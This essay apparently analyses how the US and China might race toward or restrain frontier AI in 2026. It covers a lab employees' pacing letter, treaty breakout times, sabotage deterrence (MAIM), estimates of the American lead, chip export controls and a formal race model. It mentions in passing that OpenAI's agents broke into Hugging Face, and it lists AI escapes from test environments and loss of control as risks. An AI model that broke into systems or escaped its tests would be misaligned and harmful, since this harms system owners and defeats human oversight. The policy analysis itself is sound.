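The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 asked only for an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development together. They did not ask anyone to use those tools yet. They wrote that AI research might soon become automatic, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They also said that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone.

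akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list made on 28 July, counted 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. They were a small minority of each company's staff, but many were senior. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Altman, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

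The modest request attracted people with very different views on slowing AI development. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). Danny Sawyer of Google wrote on the letter's website that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, The Decoder reports. Fortune (2026) suggests that the letter's careful wording may also reflect the American government's recent restrictions on models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

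MIRI's draft and the letter differ most over when to act. Scher and colleagues want limits now because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and a developer may find out only after training it. The letter's signatories don't specify the timing, the limits, the penalties or what "pacing" means. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers in one country or worldwide build AI above a certain level of ability. Parrack uses the word to mean running AI research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the compute companies use for it, while people continue to use AI as before.

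The letter is therefore compatible with agreeing limits either before or after gaining a decisive lead. Someone who wants limits first can sign it to prepare for an early agreement. Amodei could sign it and, two months later, still insist that China must not overtake the United States. Soares complained that the letter understated the danger. If engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, he wrote, officials would close it immediately. Mowshowitz thought stronger language would have driven signatories away, and he was probably right, given how little they agreed on.

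### If a few months of cheating could decide everything

Aschenbrenner objects that in a treaty between equals, both sides have reason to cheat when a few months of secret progress would be decisive. The same objection applies to any limits agreed before anyone has a decisive lead. Whether the limits hold depends on breakout time, the time a country would need to get from its first violation to a decisive advantage. The other side must be able to notice and respond before then.

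If inspectors take two months to discover a secret project, and the other country then resumes its own work at once, the cheater has a two-month lead. At an ordinary pace of research, that lead is probably not decisive. But if AI systems are doing the research and progress is ten times as fast, the lead is equivalent to twenty months of progress at the ordinary pace, which falls within the one to three years that Aschenbrenner thinks could bring overwhelming military superiority.

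Scher and colleagues at MIRI argue that an AI project would be hard to keep secret. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. A country would have to obtain, house, power and run the chips, and inspectors or spies could notice at any stage. Because each government would suspect the other of hiding chips, Scher and colleagues reject voluntary declarations and want inspectors to find the hardware themselves.

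This works less well against a government that cheats openly. It could expel the inspectors and start training on chips it already had, and the paper acknowledges that breakout time might then be too short. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to intervene. The draft leaves the chips in place so people can keep using existing AI, and relies on the threat of enforcement to deter an open violation.

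Breakout also takes longer if the limits come early, while AI is still far from being able to do AI research. MIRI's authors designed their agreement to take effect before that point. Once a model can do much of the research, they warn, inspectors must control how people run it as well as how they train new ones. Thousands of copies working on better algorithms could easily pass for ordinary commercial use. In November 2025 they judged that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. By September 2026, Amodei believed AI had begun to speed up its own development. If he was right, an agreement already needed the more intrusive controls on how models are run.

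If governments take the danger seriously only as late as Aschenbrenner expects, they will negotiate when breakout is quickest and an agreement is hardest to keep. There are some signs of earlier concern. Chinese safety guidance now names self-improving models and escapes from test environments as risks, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. But in September Bessent ruled out a pause. Scher and colleagues propose starting with openness and confidence-building measures, and adding heavier restrictions as governments become willing to accept them. Those early stages would need much the same tools the employees requested.

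## Three other answers: mutual deterrence, dominance without an offer, and doubt that a lead can be decisive

People who want the lead first and people who want limits first both hope that Washington and Beijing will eventually reach an agreement. Other views are that the two countries might restrain each other with threats, that the United States might try to win without planning to offer anything afterwards, and that AI might change economies and armies too slowly for any lead to become decisive.

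### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that if one country tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power dares to attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

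In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could let a country overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States should build it first and then reassure the others, but Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that reassurance would work. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. A government that expects to become helpless has every reason to attack the project while it still can. If the leading country knows this, it also knows that rushing is likely to get its data centre destroyed, so it has a reason to hold back even if the two countries don't trust each other.

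Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a major power could easily sabotage a rival's AI development. The data centres that train frontier models are so large and hot that companies cannot easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. An attacker would probably start by secretly interfering with a training run. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down. Nuclear deterrence requires an arsenal that could survive a first strike, but sabotage does not, because it comes before the event it is meant to prevent. The threat of sabotage can also deter even if the victim would never learn who was responsible.

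The threats keep the peace only if governments tell each other which projects would provoke an attack and how they would escalate. Governments also have to let each other check what their data centres are doing, at first by spying and later through inspections and ways of verifying where chips are. And they have to leave the data centres vulnerable, since fortifying them would look like preparing to break out. Hendrycks and Khoja want this arrangement to last for some years, until states can move to one that is easier to verify. They expect it to lead to enforceable agreements, because it would give wary governments a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse.

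Leaving projects vulnerable conflicts with the plans for a secure lead. Amodei wants better protection against model theft. A defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, counted stealing model weights as sabotage because it narrows the gap. A company that secures its weights therefore leaves its rival with fewer alternatives to violence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if frontier projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on missiles and become dangerously unstable.

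### Where the line is and who could see it

Hendrycks has said that some projects should provoke an attack, such as one in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no people involved. He expects such a project to take months to produce superintelligence, long enough for a rival to notice the work and disrupt it.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, the institute that later drafted the treaty against superintelligence, objects that this line comes very late and that a country could cross it gradually. Each new model helps researchers a little more than the last, so no single release looks like the one that crosses the line. A company that only wants a better programming model will probably also get one that is better at AI research. Developers often cannot predict what a model will be able to do, and they can improve it a good deal after training ends. A foreign government that relied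 on spies would know even less.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that the United States would use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure. Outsiders don't know exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. The comparison is limited because everyone would notice a blackout, leaving doubt mainly about the response, whereas a rival may not know whether automated research has crossed the line at all. If Amodei is right that AI has begun to speed up its own development, it would be hard to identify the month in which that process crossed Hendrycks's line.

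Wildeford and Delaney add that a government might hide a project underground or spread it over many sites. Even if rivals could see the buildings, they might misjudge what the models inside could do. Inspections would help, but MIRI finds the reasoning circular because a state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, yet it cannot make that threat convincing until inspections show when the other side has crossed the line. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold fears that a sudden jump in ability could surprise governments.

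Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could lead to mistaken attacks, but they attribute this risk to the race for superintelligence rather than to their own proposal. They argue that intelligence agencies would watch rival laboratories with or without it. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks an unmanaged race would be calm, but it doesn't show that threats of sabotage would make the race safer while governments still cannot tell a dangerous project from a harmless one.

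Sabotage may also fail to stop a project. MIRI notes that the Stuxnet worm, which attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have hit. Developers who discover interference with a training run can return to an earlier saved copy of the model. In role-playing exercises about a race for superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, which slowed both projects but did not stop them. MIRI acknowledges that this is a small sample.

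Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a government might go ahead despite the threat, because giving up its project would be about as bad as losing it to an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even then, because the racing country would have to divert money from research to defences, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. That would slow a determined rival, which is much less than the word "assured" implies. Sabotage would also carry some risk of war, and it is uncertain whether China would accept that risk.

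MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of those chips, because both are easier to monitor. This would deal with much of the detection problem, but it would also forbid a lot of AI development that Hendrycks and his colleagues want to allow. In practice, the policy would start with limits on AI development and use sabotage to punish violations.

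### Winning without naming terms

The Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. In its introduction, the president called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The administration planned to speed up permits for data centres, cut regulations, export American AI to allies, enforce chip controls more strictly and test frontier models for national security risks. Much of this resembles the programme Anthropic published in May 2026. But Anthropic wants a lead partly as leverage for an agreement, and the administration did not say what it would offer China once the United States was far enough ahead.

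The case for this policy depends on how bad it would be to lose. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," Bessent said on 8 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He suggested that even the large American defence budget would then fail to protect the country. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If Bessent is right, slowing down is reckless unless China is sure to slow down too.

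The administration accepts some precautions. Bessent told a US House committee that the administration had spent six months on a framework to speed up innovation while keeping AI safe. He called the aim "the optimal growth rate", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. He also warned against letting the largest AI companies shape the rules to suit themselves, and said it was very important to keep advanced chips from other countries.

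Bessent has sometimes come close to arguing for building a lead before negotiating. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he told CNBC in May that he did not think there would be talks with China on AI if China were ahead. He therefore already saw the American lead as the reason for the talks. But he went on to describe American practices and values that the United States would "roll out" to the world, and did not describe a bargain in which China would get something for its restraint.

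The talks since September have changed what the administration will discuss more than they have changed its aims. When Trump agreed to the incident channel that month, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. The dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development, as ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, but Trump still opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

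The understanding on military AI is a partial exception. If Bessent's account is accurate, the United States has accepted a limit on how it uses AI while it is ahead. It has not accepted a limit on how fast it develops AI, and it has not said what terms it would offer China if China lost the race.

If a country offers no terms, its rival has little to gain by stopping. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, has said that China will never allow any country to achieve AI dominance, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. The policy also has no stopping point, because Bessent did not indicate in his September remarks what would count as winning. American companies could keep racing long after China stopped being a threat. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States might lose the race, and like Tegmark they fear that the winner could lose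 control of its AI. The administration's interest in an incident channel suggests that it takes accidents seriously, but so far it has not treated them as a reason to slow down.

### If power comes through adoption

Aschenbrenner's plan and the administration's policy both assume that better AI can quickly give a country overwhelming power. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that new technologies work this way. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studied earlier industrial revolutions and concluded that a country gained most by spreading a broadly useful technology throughout its economy, even if other countries led in the most advanced industries.

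In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals. The United States had less impressive science, but it trained many mechanical engineers, spread machine tools across industries, and became the leading economic power. A century later, many Americans feared that Japanese companies' strength in electronics would let Japan overtake them. Ding argues that the United States kept its place because computers spread more widely through its economy than through Japan's.

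If AI follows the same pattern, a lead of a few months in the best models is a poor guide to which country will be stronger in twenty years. Training ordinary engineers and helping businesses use AI would matter more. Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them, so his theory doesn't imply that China will win. But Chinese policymakers seem to share his priorities, if Chan's account is right.

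Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI models can improve quickly, but that building products with them and getting those products adopted takes far longer. Factory owners got little out of electricity until they had redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them, which took decades. Hospitals and other places where mistakes can kill have good reasons to adopt AI slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too.

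New weapons also take time. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon and the military analyst Paul Scharre, who point out that even the most brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they can be used. Fearon also argues that a country could protect its nuclear deterrent with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Wildeford and Delaney think China could stay competitive by stealing the leading model. If these arguments are right, China could be well behind and still be able to refuse, so the moment when Aschenbrenner wants to make his offer may never come.

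In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues that there is little evidence that China is racing to superintelligence and that American talk of such a race could help to start it. He could be right even if AI turned out to spread very fast. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet appear determined to race. They want the United States to avoid provoking a race and to improve AI safety both alone and with other countries.

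The large gains in AI's abilities in 2026 do not refute the argument about adoption, because its supporters expected models to improve. In a joint article in November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with members of the AI Futures Project, who expect much faster change, that AI would probably soon reach top scores on most existing tests but might keep failing at mundane tasks. Scharre was still stressing the practical obstacles in 2026. But Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted in the joint article that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. So what people and organisations manage to do with AI matters more as evidence than its test scores.

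Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. These are only opinions about something unprecedented, but Ding's cases have a related weakness, because none of the technologies he studied could do research on its own successor.

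The argument that adoption will be slow is also weaker for software. A company that automates its own AI research doesn't have to wait for hospitals or factories to change. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July without a new weapon or a trained army. A country with a large lead might therefore be able to attack its rival's computer networks years before it could build better missile defences. Nobody knows how much such attacks would help against a rival whose nuclear weapons still worked.

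## Can the United States and its allies gain a lead large enough?

Anthropic wants American models to be 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028, and Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of about two years. Most estimates from 2026 put the lead at four to eight months. If it is six months, the United States would have to double it to reach the bottom of Anthropic's range and quadruple it to reach the top.

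### How far ahead American models are

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It gave each AI model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and modelled the chance of success as depending only on the difference between the two. An extra 200 points of ability triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time. CAISI put DeepSeek's lag at about eight months because it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then that old.

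DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. The company chose which tests to report, whereas CAISI picked its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public. The measured gap depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent on one mathematics competition, but on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and DeepSeek 44.

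Comparisons in percentages are hard to interpret for the same reason. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, found that Chinese models were 6 per cent behind in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 per cent in October. A shrinking percentage may mean that China is catching up, or that the tests have become too easy to tell good models apart.

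Other estimates compare open-weight models with closed American ones. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the Chinese model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

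The American advantage looks larger in hacking. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models at building the parts of websites that users see, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). CAISI and the British institute then tested whether Kimi could turn software flaws into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it scored 32.2 per cent, against 76.2 per cent at the American frontier. CAISI warns that its estimate of Kimi's overall hacking ability is uncertain because the test had only 41 tasks. But hacking matters more to national power than web design does, so an average over many tests may understate the American lead in the most important skills.

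### What a lead in months is worth

One rough measure of an AI's ability is the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Suppose this length doubles every four months in both countries. If one country is L months ahead, its AI can do tasks 2^(L/4) times as long as the other's.

| Lead | Whose figure | Ratio of task lengths | Leader's tasks if the follower manages 10 hours |
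|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | UK institute's lower estimate | 2 | 20 hours |
| 8 months | CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 | 40 hours |
| 12 months | Anthropic's lower target | 8 | 80 hours |
| 24 months | Anthropic's upper target, and Aschenbrenner's | 64 | 640 hours, or 16 working weeks |

A lead can also get shorter in months while the gap in ability grows. If the doubling time fell from eight months to four while the lead fell from eight months to five, the ratio of the leader's ability to the follower's would rise from 2 to about 2.4. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Kimi was six months behind, a smaller lag than that of earlier Chinese models, but added that "the months are denser now".

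Even a lead of a factor of 64 would not necessarily give the leader military superiority. An AI that can do five-minute tasks is ahead of one that can do five-second tasks by a factor of 60, but neither would be much use in a war. The leader needs its AI to do something that changes the military balance, such as reliably finding submarines, while the follower can't do the same or defend against it. The leader also has to build the weapons, which may take longer than the lead lasts.

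Software could shorten that delay. Anthropic expects armed forces to start using new abilities in targeting, hacking or controlling drone swarms within weeks. With early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws in April 2026 than in all of 2025. A government with sole access to such a model could have used those flaws to break into computers. An eight-month lead would give it about that long to do so before its rival had the same tool, and the benefit would depend on what it could achieve in that time.

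### What could widen the gap

The United States is much further ahead in chips than in models. Anthropic cites an analysis of Nvidia's and Huawei's product plans, which found that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that if the United States tightened its controls, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry. Anthropic's paper does not explain how either estimate was reached, so it is hard to judge how reliable they are.

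The two figures measure different things. The Huawei comparison, where 4 per cent amounts to an advantage of 25 to 1, covers one year's production at two companies. It leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, the American chips that Chinese companies already have, and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The 11-to-1 estimate covers the compute available to each country's whole AI industry, and it depends on policies that Washington had not fully adopted.

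Huawei is growing fast. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, says Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The article gives no source. Even if the number is right, Huawei could almost double its output and still fall further behind Nvidia, which is also growing and whose best chips are more powerful.

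More compute may also add less to the lead than the ratios suggest. Suppose China's compute triples each year, a rate chosen only for illustration, while better methods cut the calculations it needs by another factor of three, the rate Scher and colleagues estimated. China then gains a factor of nine annually, so a 9-to-1 disadvantage, roughly Parrack's estimate of the present one, would leave it a year behind. If the tighter controls raised the ratio to 11 to 1, China would be about 13 months behind, only one month more. The measured gap is shorter than a year, probably in part because Chinese companies learn from American ones.

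Money helps the United States mainly because its companies can spend it on the best chips. Greg Allen told a US Senate subcommittee in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* that five American companies expected to invest more than $450 billion in AI in 2026. The whole Apollo programme cost $326 billion in today's money. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. He has also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results with the weaker Nvidia chips they were then allowed to buy.

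Automated AI research might turn the advantage in chips into a much longer lead, because progress would then depend more on chips and less on human researchers, and China has excellent researchers. Anthropic expects the country with more compute to find better methods faster. But it also says Chinese laboratories already use American models in their research. An American company could stop this by keeping its best model to itself, but it would lose sales that help pay for its chips.

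### How Chinese companies keep up

On 8 September the FBI and two other US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Anthropic says the developers open thousands of fraudulent accounts and collect the models' answers. Observers disagree about how much this helps them. The White House claimed that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, but Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* notes that some experts doubt it. Mowshowitz thinks distillation clearly explains part of Kimi's abilities, but nowhere near all of them.

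American companies have made distillation harder by detecting suspicious accounts and hiding the reasoning that their models produce before answering. But they cannot stop Chinese researchers from reading published papers, hiring people with experience abroad or learning from a rival's success which approaches are worth trying. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could learn nothing from American work, so that may be close to the largest lead this kind of policy could produce. A lead of that size would reach the bottom of Anthropic's range but fall well short of two years.

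Stealing the weights of the best American model could erase a lead much faster. China would still have fewer chips to run and improve the model, so American companies might pull ahead again. But they would have lost the period of sole access that makes a lead useful.

Chinese companies also use American chips without importing them, by renting time on chips in other countries. In 2023 the Commerce Department barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for" a Chinese company. As The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, the rule did not clearly cover such rentals, and Southeast Asian countries soon became some of the largest importers. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, train their best models in data centres there.

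Smuggling is harder to measure. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Allen puts the price of a leading AI chip at $25,000 to $60,000, so those servers could have contained at most about 100,000 chips. By May 2026, the US government had approved almost nine times that many for sale.

### American controls in December 2026

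Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and in January the Commerce Department began considering applications case by case. Sales to China and Macau could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). By 11 May the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

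The Chinese government was one reason for the delay. It wanted its companies to use domestic chips, and in August it was deciding on H200 imports case by case, as James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In July, an American official told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

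Nvidia then earned $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October from licensed sales of the H200 and chips of the same generation to China. Financial Express cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 chips at $25,000 each. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

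The US government restricted Chinese companies' access to rented compute in the same month. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By comparison, the largest AI data centre in March 2025 had more than 200,000 chips. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters now also need licences to export to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)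 lists an exemption for qualifying American-owned customers.

The rule controls the chips that data centres use. The Remote Access Security Act would also let the Commerce Department license remote access to those chips, as Kasanmascheff (2026) explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January, but the Senate has not.

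In early December congressional leaders cleared three other bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill, Maggie Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The three bills were not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop American companies from selling China chips of the Blackwell generation, one step above the H200, for at least 18 months. It also aims to stop Chinese companies from using such chips remotely. A version discussed in November would have made the ban permanent.
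- The MATCH Act would have the United States negotiate with its allies over chip-making machines and then apply its own controls to foreign companies. ASML, which expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, would need American permission to service restricted machines there.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad, by location or by inventory.

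The allies matter most for the MATCH Act, because the coalition's control of chip-making depends on Dutch and Japanese companies. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Trump administration gave technical advice on the bills without endorsing them. The bills' prospects improved after American officials concluded that a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had worked for Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying restricted chips to China.

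The former congressman writing in Townhall opposes the bills because he thinks controls encourage China to replace American technology. He compares these controls with the 1998 limits on satellite exports, which he voted for. Foreign companies responded to those limits by building satellites without American parts and took business from American manufacturers.

Allen accepts that controls made China more determined to produce its own chips, but he doubts that determination is enough. China came to dominate solar cells without any American controls. The memory-chip maker YMTC put more than 800 people to work on replacing American technology in 2019, before any significant controls applied to it. And SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors, has been stuck for years on a generation of chips that the leading manufacturers reached in 2018. Allen's evidence suggests that controls can delay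 China until 2028, the date in Anthropic's plan, but it gives less indication of how long they would work after that.

The rental rule shows early signs of having an effect. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, has delayed releases for lack of chips and that data centres in Asia have capacity they cannot rent out. It suggests that the new limits on rentals and distillation could put Chinese models up to nine months behind. A nine-month lead would be a real gain for the United States, but it would still be shorter than the one Anthropic wants.

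### Neither government can measure the lead well

Before Kimi K3 came out in July, estimates that China was six to twelve months behind had reassured American officials. The day after the release, Axios declared the lead erased. Within about a week, a Semafor columnist wrote that early technical opinion of the model was "meh", and compared the usual tests to take-home exams that are easy to cheat on. Kimi fell from third in the world on one index in July to ninth in September, and by late November people were talking of a nine-month gap. Mowshowitz noted at the time of the release that an unofficial estimate put Kimi exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, so the gap had probably changed much less than opinions about it.

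Better tests would help only with models that outsiders can examine. CAISI could run DeepSeek V4 Pro itself because the weights were public, but Anthropic says Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models private. Neither government can easily test the other country's closed or unreleased models.

Even if both sides knew the exact size of the lead, neither would know whether it was decisive. Zilan Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and she concluded that in practice they wanted as large a lead as possible. She also found that people treated China's electricity supply, data and engineers as signs that it was catching up, although these advantages cannot make up for its shortage of chips.

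The United States could therefore gain a decisive lead without recognising it, and keep racing when it could stop and offer China terms. It could also overestimate its lead. If American leaders thought they were twelve months ahead but were only six, pausing AI development for nine months would leave them three months behind.

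## Would a country with a large lead slow down?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a two-year lead partly so that it can use some of that time for safety. He calls this "cashing in" parts of the lead. At a dangerous moment in automated AI research, the leading country might pause for six months or move a large share of its chips to research on keeping AI under control.

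Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, proposes something milder. Democracies would hold autocracies back for a few years by denying them chips and chip-making machines. The democracies could use that time to build AI more carefully, while still going fast enough to win comfortably. Amodei expects this to slow the pace only slightly. He doesn't think the delay could last longer than a few years, because the autocracies would learn to make their own chips.

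A country that slows down for safety uses up part of its lead. If the follower keeps going at the same pace, a six-month stop cuts a 24-month lead to 18 months and a 12-month lead to six, which is about what the United States had in 2026. Aschenbrenner also wants the lead to bring military superiority and to convince China that it has lost, and every month used for caution leaves less time for those purposes. A government would slow down only if it wanted safety more than the other things a lead can provide.

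### How much care a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models how careful a leader can be without losing. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

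A team gets 1 point if its own AI works, 1 − e points if another team's AI works, and 0 points if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Overtaking would therefore earn it slightly less than s − Δ points on average. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower gets 1 − e points when it does, which comes to s(1 − e). The follower stays behind as long as

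s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the most safety it can have while still winning, which is s = Δ/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.4, the leader can choose a safety level of s = 0.5 without giving the follower a reason to overtake, because the follower expects about 0.3 points either way. If the leader chose s = 0.7, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.5. It would then expect just under 0.5 points, compared with 0.42 if it stayed behind.

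| Change from the starting case | Δ | e | Leader's safety, s | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Lead doubles | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |
| Hostility doubles | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Both double | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Lead grows by half, hostility doubles | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |

A bigger lead increases safety only if it grows by a larger proportion than hostility does. If the United States doubled its lead in a way that also doubled hostility, it would be no safer than before, and if its lead grew by less than that, it would be less safe.

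Armstrong and colleagues give both teams the same enmity, e, but the derivation uses only the follower's, because the follower decides whether to gamble. In this model, the more Beijing minds an American victory, the less cautious the United States is. A coalition that openly seeks military superiority over China gives Beijing more reason to mind. Halving e in the starting case also makes development safer, raising s to 1, just as doubling the lead does. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects.

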